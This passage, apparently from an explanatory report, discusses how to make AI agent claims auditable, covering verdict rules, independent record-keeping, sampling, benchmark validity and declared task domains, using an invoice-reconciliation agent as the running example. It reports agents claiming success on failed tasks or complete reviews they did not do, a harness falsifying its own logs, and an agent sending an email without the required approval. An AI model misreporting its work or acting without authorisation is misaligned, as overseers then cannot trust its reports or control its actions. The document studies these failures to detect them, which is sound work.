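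Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the 2020 report, argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should have more freedom than this. They want auditors to be able to define their own criteria, instead of only confirming the ones a company prefers, and to adjust the scope as problems emerge. That makes sense for an audit looking for unknown dangers. For a capability claim, an auditor can add any tests that seem useful, but the verdict on the published claim should still follow the published rule.

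### Four elements and three verdicts

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapt the accountants' preconditions to agents. They call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before any verdict:

- the policy that the agent is supposed to follow, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
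- the decision rule

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies no scope, policy, decision rule or records. For a claim that every action in scope complied with a policy, the decision rule allows three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that an action in scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

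The third verdict stops a developer from presenting a lack of recorded failures as success, and a critic from presenting a lack of recorded successes as failure.

### One email claim, five states of the evidence

In the worked example, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues rewrite this as a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Before the agent sends such an email, P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the exact attachment.

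Three systems keep the records. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs deliveries. Every external email must pass through the gateway. The example then considers the claim under five states of the evidence, A to E.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and allows emails to any address. The March claim is undecidable because the configuration doesn't show which emails the agent sent.

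In state B, the three logs are consistent for one email. The server logged a person's approval three seconds before the agent's entry, and the gateway logged a delivery one second after that entry, with the same recipient and attachment. This email met the policy, but the claim about March also requires matching records for every other delivery.

State C contradicts the claim. The agent sent an attachment to a press address after a user clicked to confirm in the chat window. The gateway logged the delivery, but the server's complete log for the period contains no grant for it. A click in the agent's own interface does not count as a grant under P-7. The user may well have meant to send the email, but the verdict does not address intent.

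In state D, the agent's log lists no grant for an email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. The verdict on that email is undecidable because a grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be wrong.

In state E, the agent's log has a valid digital signature and lists three emails, while the gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have sent it from that account. The verdict is again undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

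Zhao and colleagues constructed all these records for teaching. They ran no agent and state that they did not test the method. They suggest testing it by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Why support needs a second writer

One email was enough to contradict the March claim, but no number of compliant emails in the agent's log could support it. Zhao and colleagues prove this by supposing that two possible histories of March would leave the same records, with the claim true in one and false in the other. Anyone who reads only those records must give both histories the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the history in which the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong for the one in which it is true, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

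Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, which lists two approved emails. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and not logged it. The log would be the same either way, so it can't support the claim. Signing the log doesn't help, because a signature protects only existing entries and the third email has no entry. The auditor needs a record that the agent doesn't write and that would have captured the third email.

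Contradicting the claim is easier than confirming it. If the gateway shows that the agent sent an email and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, those records are consistent only with a violation.

The proofs assume that independent writers are accurate and that the agent's side may leave things out but never invents them. The second assumption is generous. In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues made a harness falsify its own records in 28 runs, omitting a reply from the model in 14 and inserting a sentence the model never produced in the other 14. The harness also sealed each record with a hash chain, which reveals edits made after sealing, and all 28 false records passed the hash check.

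Dai and colleagues also tested the remedy. They kept a separate ledger outside the harness and compared it with the harness's own records, using rules they had fixed before the records existed. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Among AI models that read the records without the ledger, the one that raised the fewest false alarms noticed only about half of the alterations. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, so developers currently have to add a separate ledger themselves.

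### From conduct to a success rate

Unlike the email claim, which is about conduct in a past month, a capability claim is about a success rate on work the agent hasn't attempted yet. Zhao and colleagues don't cover sampling, so a developer using their method has to add it, along with a success criterion.

Contradicting a claim is often easier than supporting it, but much of that difference disappears when the claim states a rate. One unapproved email refutes a claim about "every email", but one failed month is compatible with a 90% success rate. Even 30 failed months show little unless the total is known, since 30 failures in 1,000 months is a 97% success rate. Supporting or contradicting a rate therefore requires a complete list of attempts, which neither the developer nor the critic should keep.

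Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, show how to fix a claim about a rate in advance. Their protocol tests whether an AI research agent could have reached its result without the experiments it ran. Fresh agents receive the same starting information but no experimental results, and the auditors count how many reach the same score. If none of $n$ independent attempts does, the upper limit on the true rate is

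$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk of error that the auditors accepted beforehand. In two audits none of 96 attempts succeeded, which with $\alpha = 0.01$ puts the true rate below 4.7%. The researchers ran these audits themselves, without the independent authority that their protocol requires for a formal certificate.

Two of the protocol's rules would suit the invoice agent. Every audit that starts uses part of the total allowance for error, even if nobody finishes it, so a developer can't abandon an audit that is going badly and start another with the allowance intact. Auditors can also return a verdict of "inconclusive", but they must say whether the cause was an incomplete audit or statistical uncertainty.

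With 200 independent months, a 90% claim can receive any of the three verdicts. Thirty or more failures contradict it, as before, 11 or fewer support it, and anything from 12 to 29 leaves it undecided. An agent that succeeds exactly 90% of the time would have 11 or fewer failures only about 1.7% of the time. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would have the 90% claim supported about 70% of the time, which gives developers a reason to claim a lower rate than they expect.

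Auditors also have rules for sampling. *ISA (NZ) 530 Audit Sampling* (2011), the New Zealand External Reporting Board's (XRB) version of the international standard, requires that every item in the population have a chance of selection and that the auditor clearly understand what counts as a deviation. An auditor may treat a bad result as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after further work has shown with a high degree of certainty that it is unrepresentative.

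The XRB standard is also stricter about missing documents than Zhao and colleagues' approach. If the auditor can't examine an item because its documents are missing, and no alternative procedure is suitable, the item counts as a deviation. Suppose the agent fails 28 months out of 200 and its output for another four is missing. Zhao and colleagues' approach would leave the claim undecidable. Under the XRB standard, the four missing months would count as failures, and the total of 32 would contradict the claim.

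The stricter rule seems right when the developer was responsible for the missing record, since the developer could otherwise escape a bad verdict by losing files. It would be unfair when the customer was responsible, because a hostile customer could create failures by losing invoices. The claim should therefore specify, for each record, which party it counts against if it is missing.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, protects against cherry-picking only if the data don't exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, note that anyone can privately run a released model repeatedly until a set-up gives the desired answer. They suggest committing to a procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this with seven set-ups that had produced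 a false result on the previous model, and six did not produce it on the new one.

The invoice claim covers one fixed version of the agent, so the test needs new invoices rather than a new model. A developer who publishes the claim in December and accepts a test on invoices from January onwards cannot have tuned the agent to them. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adds that researchers should disclose how many versions of the instructions they tried beforehand and decide in advance how to treat refusals and malformed answers. In the invoice test, both should count as failures, as they would for a bookkeeper.

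### Who keeps the record of correct matches

Agents often report success when they have failed, so an agent's own report is an unreliable record of whether a month succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' statements with the actual state of the software they were using. On one benchmark, agents that explicitly signal completion reported success in 75.8% of their failures. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. An invoice agent's "matched" label could be wrong in the same way.

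Checking that the totals agree is not enough either. On one set of cases in *FinBalance* (2026), a benchmark for reconciling accounts across several documents, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. If a supplier sends two invoices for €400 and the firm has paid one, an agent that matches the payment to the wrong invoice will still get every total right. So the success criterion has to require the correct pairs, and someone has to write them down.

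That person should not work for the developer, and should finish before seeing the agent's answer, since a plausible list of matches could influence a tired accountant. The firm's own bookkeeper is a reasonable second choice but may have a dispute with the developer. The best arrangement is probably for the accountants' association that runs the MonthEnd test to appoint two accountants, and for a third to settle disagreements. The records for the claim would then be:

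| Record | Who writes it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| List of months drawn and runs started | The association | Whether anyone dropped or repeated a month |
| Invoices | The suppliers; the association copies the folder before the run | What the agent had to match |
| Bank statement | The bank | Which payments took place |
| Matches and exceptions | The agent; the association stores them when the run ends | What the agent answered |
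| Correct matches and exceptions | Two accountants who have not seen the agent's answer | Whether the month succeeded |
| Identifiers of the model, tools and permissions in each run | The model's provider and the association | Whether the agent was version 3.1 as shipped |

The last row comes from another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the claim that "the deployed agent is the one we documented". To check it, an auditor compares the identifiers in the run's records with those of the documented version. The identifiers must cover the model, its tool descriptions, and each control on what the agent may do, such as an approval step. Without this check, a developer could pass the test with a stronger agent than the one it sells.

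A completed table can still contain false entries. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) distinguishes a record's form, which software can check, from its truth, which nobody can establish from the record alone. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records. This is harder to do when the records have independent writers, because one writer's false entry will usually conflict with another's entry.

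With these additions, the invoice claim becomes:

> Version 3.1 of the agent, with the model and harness we ship, reconciles at least 90% of months within our declared domain. The claim covers January to June 2027 at the firms that register with the accountants' association by 31 December 2026. The association draws 200 of these firms at random, and one month from each. The agent gets one attempt per month. A month succeeds if the agent pairs every paid invoice with the right payment and lists every exception and no false ones, judged against the accountants' reconciliation. A run that stops early, leaves no output or uses any other configuration counts as a failure. If a firm's papers are incomplete, the association replaces that month with the next on its list before anyone opens the agent's answer. Thirty or more failures contradict the claim, 11 or fewer support it, and any other result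 leaves it undecided. We will publish the result in every case.

### Do such narrow claims help buyers?

A buyer could object that this claim is auditable only because it covers so little. It applies to one version, for six months, at firms that volunteered. Zhao and colleagues concede that the rewritten claim in their own example is "narrower than the statement". It leaves out emails without attachments, lets one approval cover a batch of documents, and applies to a single version of the policy. A client worried about confidential text in the body of an email learns nothing from it.

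The objection is correct that the rewritten claim covers fewer emails, but the original statement was less valuable than it appeared. A client who read "a person approves every external email" would have felt reassured about all of them, with no way to discover that the reassurance was false. With the rewritten claim, the client can see that it leaves out emails without attachments and ask for a claim about those.

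A developer could still exploit a narrow scope by choosing the one claim its agent is sure to pass. Under the IAASB standard, when an engagement covers only part of a subject, the practitioner should consider whether that part meets the users' needs and whether the organisation has left out more significant activities with worse results. An engagement is also more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped to choose the criteria. For the invoice agent, the association could ask small firms which failures cost them most before the developer writes the claim. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which includes a task on screening supplier invoices, treats a missed problem as the more serious error and scores it separately. If the firms agree with that ranking, they could ask for a second limit, on the number of months in which the agent overlooks an unpaid invoice.

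## Do test results carry over to untested work?

The developer admits on the model card for version 3.1 that it never tested the agent on a firm with more than one bank account, but its 90% claim includes such firms anyway. For a firm with three accounts, the claim is therefore untested. Most buyers of a general-purpose agent are in this position for most of the work they want done, because no test includes their suppliers, their bank or next year's jobs. A developer can either limit its claims to what it has tested, which gives these buyers no claim about most of their work, or predict how the agent will do on untested work. People who otherwise agree on how to word claims carefully disagree about whether test scores can support such a prediction.

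### A score, a class of tasks and an ability

Suppose the agent scores 93.7% on MonthEnd, the accountants' test. The developer could report only that score, or it could make the broader claim that the agent reconciles at least 90% of months at any firm in its declared domain. It could also claim that the agent "understands bookkeeping".

Repeating the test could refute the first claim, and testing the agent on new months of books from new firms could refute the second. It is hard to say what would refute the third, because if the agent fails on a Lyon bakery's books, the developer can reply that it understands bookkeeping but made a mistake, as good bookkeepers sometimes do.

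*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the test. In an example from a Stanford HAI guide, accurate arithmetic is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent. Stanford HAI raises the same objection when companies cite GPQA, a respected set of multiple-choice science questions, to support broad claims about reasoning.

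Another of the guide's examples now looks dated. In September 2025, Stanford HAI warned against concluding that a model had reached expert-level mathematical reasoning from its performance on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It said such reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and much else. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a much more difficult test, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. The warning was wrong if read as a forecast that models would stay at contest level.

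Inferring research ability from contest scores was still weak reasoning in 2025, even though the conclusion has since come largely true. Models' work on actual research settled the question, which contest scores could not do. An open problem has no answer key for a model to memorise, and mathematicians want the solution for its own sake, so nobody needs to argue that success on it predicts success on other work. The equivalent test for bookkeeping is keeping a real firm's books.

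### Grover's museum

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case against general claims. Its title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum has rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, and its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

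"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" compares benchmarks of "visual understanding" or "language understanding" to a children's-book museum that claims to hold everything in the world. Any benchmark contains only the data that certain people collected for some purpose. To measure a general ability, its builders would have to choose tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability, but they mostly used what was available. One older collection of datasets led many researchers to compete over the best classifier for irises or mushrooms, with no visible effect on botany or the study of fungi.

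Raji and colleagues do approve of how benchmarks were originally used in speech recognition and machine translation, where the task was practical and narrow and people could ask whether the test reflected that task.

The museum argument, that benchmarks are finite, is strong against claims about abilities and fairly weak against claims about a well-defined class of tasks. Every sample is finite, but a poll of 1,000 voters can predict an election because there is a list of voters to draw from. An outsider can also sample "months of invoices at firms with fewer than 20 employees", because that describes a population. Nobody can list the population for "language understanding" or for "whatever a customer might ask of a general-purpose agent".

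Criticism of benchmarks has grown quickly since then. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critical publications from 2014 to 2024 and found that more than half dated from 2023 or later. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that people should distrust claims of human-like reasoning because the companies that make them also profit from them. One of their examples is FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for its creation, did not disclose the arrangement until it announced its o3 model, and agreed only verbally not to train on the problems.

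That was a good reason to doubt OpenAI's early FrontierMath scores. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the models can do mathematics now, since no funding arrangement could have given them solutions that nobody had. Outsiders have reason to check a claim when the person making it has a motive to exaggerate, but the motive is little help in predicting the result of the check.

### The assumptions between a score and a claim

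Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence tests, and they have spent decades on when a test score justifies a conclusion about the person who took it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply their methods to machine learning. A score $M$ supports a larger inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$:

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

The developer should state the inference, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. The table applies four of their steps to the invoice agent.

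| Step | What the developer infers | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The agent would score about the same on other months drawn in the same way | Nobody used the test months to build the agent; the months are independent draws from one population; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on another association's test | Performance holds up when the data, the exact task and the scoring change |
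| Conceptualisation | It is this good at reconciling invoices | The test includes the essential parts of the job and every important kind of month, and its scorer tracks good work |
| Decision | A firm should use it | The firm has weighed the costs of errors, the fairness of the results and any side effects |

Both kinds of accuracy that NIST distinguishes belong to the first row. A buyer with three bank accounts needs at least the second. To claim an ability such as reasoning, a developer would also need a theory of what reasoning is, how it relates to other abilities and what observable behaviour it should produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka admit that these conditions are easier to state than to meet. It isn't clear that theories of human thinking apply to language models.

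A developer who never listed a claim's assumptions can choose afterwards which one to blame for a bad result. Writing them into the claim prevents this. For example, if the claim states that "our test months represent firms with several bank accounts", an outsider can check that assumption, and the developer can't later say that the claim meant firms with only one account.

Rankings of models can carry over to new data better than their scores do. Freiesleben and Zezulka review the evidence on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. When researchers rebuilt it with new pictures, using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. On other image collections, scores also dropped sharply while rankings stayed stable. If the same holds for agents, a firm could rely on MonthEnd to choose between two products but not to learn how many months will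 go wrong, which is what a claim of "at least 90%" is about.

### How often builders check, and what the checks find

Test builders could collect evidence for these assumptions, but many don't. Bean and colleagues narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, dated 2018 to 2024, down to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then read these and answered 21 questions about each.

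Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare models in 16.0%, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The comparison with opinion polls requires random sampling from a defined set of tasks, which 17.1% of the papers used.

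Two experts read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect), so the percentages are approximate. A test may also be good even if its paper gives no evidence of validity. But a developer who cites a benchmark score as proof of an ability has about an even chance of citing a paper that never argues that the benchmark measures that ability.

Bean and colleagues explain how convenient data can mislead. AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on it doesn't predict how a model will do with large, awkward numbers. Similarly, if MonthEnd took its invoices from accountancy textbooks, they would probably have round sums and no duplicates.

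Builders can check a test's validity by comparing its results with those of other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two requirements. Different tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). A test that meets both requirements would help predict whether a model can do new, related tasks, such as filing somebody's taxes.

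Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for this pattern in 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They ran 53 models, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems, leaving 48.

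The capability benchmarks met the first requirement but mostly failed the second. Reasoning tests ranked the models much as other reasoning tests did, but also much as knowledge tests did. The researchers then tested whether a single hidden ability per model predicted individual answers as well as a separate ability for each benchmark did. Using separate abilities for a reasoning test and a knowledge test improved the predictions by 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Doing the same for two reasoning tests improved them by 0.016. By this measure, the reasoning and knowledge tests measured the same general ability to do well on tests.

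Benchmarks with the same answer format tended to rank models alike, and this effect was about twice as strong as that of testing the same concept. When the researchers grouped benchmarks only by whether a language model marked them, the effect of the concept disappeared. Two bookkeeping tests might therefore agree mainly because the same kind of marker graded both.

BBQ is labelled a test of social bias, but its accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. A typical question describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly.

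These benchmarks all test single responses, so the study doesn't cover agents that work in many steps. Desai and colleagues also didn't remove the effect of general ability, which can make any two tests look related. The results did hold separately for models from before and after October 2024.

This evidence weakens claims about named abilities, but it partly supports using test results to make predictions. If nearly all capability tests rank models the same way, a model's rank on one test is a good guide to its rank on another, regardless of what the underlying ability is called.

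### Two tests of validity that disagree

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured how well test results carry over to benchmarks of paid work. The data came from a 6 July 2026 copy of a public leaderboard whose operator runs every model with the same harness. After exclusions, the data covered 421 configurations (each a model at one level of reasoning effort) on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate professional work or work with tools. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with scores on all 12.

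Zhu first ran a structural test, a statistical search for hidden factors that make groups of scores rise and fall together. If the four economic benchmarks measured something distinct, they should form their own factor. But by the rule Zhu had fixed beforehand, the whole set of benchmarks had only one factor.

The predictive test showed that the scores contain information that a single index misses, even though the economic benchmarks don't stand apart as a group. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A plain average of the others explained 77% of the variation between configurations. A summary with three factors explained 81%, a gain too large to put down to chance. Zhu concludes that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should say which kind of test it passed.

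The study also shows the uses and limits of a verdict rule. One hypothesis required a figure to fall by at least 15 percentage points, and when it fell by 14.9, Zhu recorded a failure. But the plan didn't say which prediction method to use, and the three-factor summary won with linear methods, which fitted best, but lost with methods based on decision trees. Zhu reports both results, but a less scrupulous researcher could have reported only the more convenient one.

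Citing the 77% as proof that scores carry over to untested work would overstate the result. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors, and the harder test of hiding all four at once remains to be done. The configurations also differ greatly in strength, partly because some are much newer. The models' release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variation, so the predictions will be less useful to a buyer choosing between two models from the same month. Zhu also predicted another benchmark score, so the result does not show how well benchmark scores predict performance on actual work.

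### Code that passes and code that people accept

Software is a good place to measure how well test results carry over to untested work, because open-source projects have maintainers who accept or reject changes. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from such projects and uses automated tests to decide whether a model's fix counts. A score of 60% means that the model's fixes passed the tests for 60% of these problems, which doesn't establish that it would resolve 60% of real problems.

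METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tests that reading. A PR (pull request) is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, after an adjustment for their own inconsistency.

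The adjustment matters because the maintainers were inconsistent. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. The rate at which they would accept the models' work was 35 percentage points below the benchmark score before adjusting for this baseline and 24 points below it afterward.

Some of the rejected changes only violated the project's style rules, but others damaged existing code or didn't fix the problem. The opposite error, in which the automated tests rejected a valid fix, occurred in only one of the 27 problems that METR checked. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every acceptable solution.

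METR cautions that the study doesn't show the models were unable to write acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and the gap may be very different today. The study does show that the score can't be taken at face value, at least for those models.

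The invoice agent could have a similar gap if its list of exceptions matched the answer key but left out the invoice numbers, which would make it useless to a bookkeeper. This is another reason for the people who will use the list to help write the success criterion. METR's baseline is also worth copying. If the association's accountants grade some human reconciliations without knowing which ones are human, and fail 10% of them, the agent's promised 95% should be compared with a human pass rate of 90%.

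### Astra and Fable at the office

More recent evidence comes from an attempt by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, to automate its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders applied the standards they would expect of human colleagues (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%.

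The same GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The 65% is the share of a marking scheme that the model satisfied, so a model could reach it without finishing a single task to the required standard.

Epoch repeated the exercise the next month with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee. Two of the six were at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

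Hong and colleagues give three reasons for the difference between benchmarks and work. Benchmark builders often design tests to separate new models from old ones, not to compare them with people. Builders also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train their models specifically for the benchmark.

Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and Epoch both set the standard and marked the work. Another employer with more routine work might have been satisfied. The results also change quickly. AI failed every task in an earlier attempt by one Epoch researcher. Still, these models are among the strongest available and were doing real tasks for people who wanted the results, and Epoch couldn't tell from their rank at the top of an index whether it could hand over the work.

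### A profile that makes predictions

The evidence so far favours the sceptics about ability labels and about treating a test score as the success rate on other work. Developers can still make predictions about untested work. Such a prediction is easy to refute if it is wrong, as long as the developer makes it before anyone does the work.

One way to do this is to publish an ability profile, a rule that turns features of a task into a predicted chance of success. The simplest version is the item response model that Desai and colleagues used on individual answers:

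$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's ability and $b$ is the difficulty of the task. If they are equal, the system succeeds half the time, and if its ability is 3 units higher, it succeeds 95% of the time. Researchers normally estimate $b$ from how other systems did on the same task, which doesn't work for a task no system has tried. A useful profile has to estimate difficulty from something people can see before any system tries the task.

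For invoices, the known failures on the model card suggest what to look at, and an accountant can count such cases before the agent starts. The developer could then write, again with invented numbers:

> Version 3.1 of the agent, with the model and harness we ship, reconciles 98% of months with no ambiguous items, 90% of months with one or two, and 70% of months with three or more. An ambiguous item is a payment that fits two or more open invoices equally well, or a credit note that covers several invoices. We have never tested the agent on firms with more than one bank account, but we predict the same rates for them. To check this, the association draws 100 months of each kind from such firms, all otherwise within our declared domain. Two accountants count the ambiguous items before the agent starts. This profile is false if the agent fails on 7 or more months of the first kind, 18 or more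 of the second, or 42 or more of the third. It is also false if a forecast of 94% for every month has a smaller average squared error than our forecasts.

If the three rates are right and the months are independent, the profile has about a 2% chance of failing the check. If the agent succeeds in just half of the hardest months, the check will detect the error about 96% of the time. If it succeeds in 80% of the middle group instead of 90%, the check will detect the error about 73% of the time.

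The last sentence of the claim is there to stop the developer from playing safe. Let $p_i$ be the predicted chance of success in month $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average squared error is

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

The expected error in this test is 0.107 with an accurate profile and 0.127 for somebody who knows only the agent's headline rate and forecasts 94% every time. A developer who cautiously predicted 80%, 70% and 50% would never reach the limits on failures if those limits were set to match, but its expected error would be 0.144, which is worse than forecasting 94% every time. The rule can also refute a profile when the agent does surprisingly well. If the agent got 85 of the 100 hardest months right, the developer would have been wrong about what makes a month hard.

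A firm can apply such a profile to its own books. If eight of last year's months had no ambiguous items, three had one or two, and one had more, the owner can expect the agent to get about 11 months out of 12 right. A wholesaler with a dozen ambiguous items every month can expect about eight, but would have expected about 11 based on the headline rate of 94%.

Sceptics can fairly object that the profile works only along the dimensions it includes. If firms often move money between their own accounts, and the agent mistakes those transfers for supplier payments, counting ambiguous items won't reveal the problem in advance. But the check would probably reveal it, and the developer would then have to add transfers to the profile or exclude such firms from the declared domain.

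A general-purpose agent needs a profile that covers different kinds of job, with features such as the number of documents, the number of steps, and whether the agent can see its own mistakes. The sharper test that Zhu describes but didn't run would work well here. The developer builds the profile without using any results from bookkeeping, publishes it, and lets outsiders choose the bookkeeping tasks. If the profile predicts success on those tasks no better than the agent's average success rate on all its other work does, the developer should stop claiming that its results carry over to bookkeeping and limit its claims to the jobs it has tested.

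## Can the limits of a general-purpose agent be stated and kept current?

Even if a developer limits its claims to the jobs it has tested, customers will ask for other jobs. Suppose the owner of a small firm asks version 3.1 of the agent to draft a contract with a new cleaning company. The agent writes four professional-looking pages into its list of exceptions, the only place it can write, and the owner signs them. The agent's declared domain covers invoices, currencies and scans, but doesn't mention contracts.

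Some people would say this was bound to happen, because an agent sold for any task has no domain to declare. Others, including Khlaaf, who draws the comparison to aircraft certification, think the lack of a domain is why a developer should make a separate claim for each application.

If the domain is "any office task", it includes the contract, and one bad contract would refute the claim. No developer would accept that, so in practice "any office task" means only that the agent will attempt whatever it is asked, which is compatible with any result. If the developer instead makes one claim per application, the contract is outside the invoice claim and a bad one doesn't count against it. This seems the better policy because it keeps the invoice claim checkable. However, the declaration for version 3.1 ends by including in the domain any circumstance it doesn't exclude. The developer meant blackouts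 and odd bank statements, but a customer could read the line as covering contracts. Writing "any circumstance of a reconciliation" would fix this.

However, writing one claim per application does not warn the owner, who has a fluently written contract and no sign that the agent has gone beyond the tasks its developer tested.

### Who notices the contract?

The owner probably won't notice when a request falls outside the declared domain, since few people reread the declaration before typing. The agent might, but *OffTopicEval* (2025), a benchmark of whether models with an assigned purpose refuse requests outside that purpose, found that every model tested was far too unreliable at this. Adding reminders to the instructions helped substantially. Those models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better, but a developer who relies on the model to notice should test it.

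*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of agent by their range of tasks and tools. A general-purpose agent has broad tools, such as a command line, a browser, or control of the screen and keyboard. A domain-specific agent has only the tools for a fixed job. An airline's booking agent, for example, may look up and refund tickets but can't access the internet or run its own code.

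By this test, the invoice agent as shipped is domain-specific, even if the same model also runs a general assistant. Because it has few tools, a developer can list what it must not do and enforce much of that list in code. Hong, She and colleagues analysed the safety and security rules in three benchmarks for domain-specific agents and found that code could enforce 74% of them, nearly always with a simple check. When the rules were only in the instructions, agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing those rules in code eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

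For the invoice agent, code could require every line of output to contain an invoice or payment number, an amount and one of three labels: "unpaid", "no invoice" or "amounts differ". A contract would fail that check and never reach the owner. The developer could then claim that the product returns only such lines, and if it ever returned a contract, the claim would be false.

The same check would severely limit a general assistant, which has to be able to return any kind of text. Withholding tools doesn't help either, because an agent can write a contract without them. Restricting tools therefore limits what an agent can do to a bank account or a database much better than it limits what the agent can write. In Hong, She and colleagues' review of 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents, only 15% of the benchmarks stated requirements that anyone could verify, and all of those were for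 domain-specific agents. The review covers safety rules rather than success rates, and it doesn't prove that nobody could write such requirements for a general agent. But it suggests that they are much easier to write once the job and the tools are fixed.

The developer of a general-purpose agent can have it add the label "The developer has not tested this job" to work outside the list of tested jobs. The agent has to judge when the label applies, so the developer would need to publish how often the agent omits it on such work.

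### A place in a hierarchy of jobs

Writing a separate claim for every job could take too long, and a customer may reasonably want to know whether an agent is good at bookkeeping in general. In *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to make such broad claims precise. They point out that researchers call agents "generalizable" for very different reasons. One such agent moves objects in various indoor settings, another also does so outdoors, and a third completes web tasks in travel, information services and shopping.

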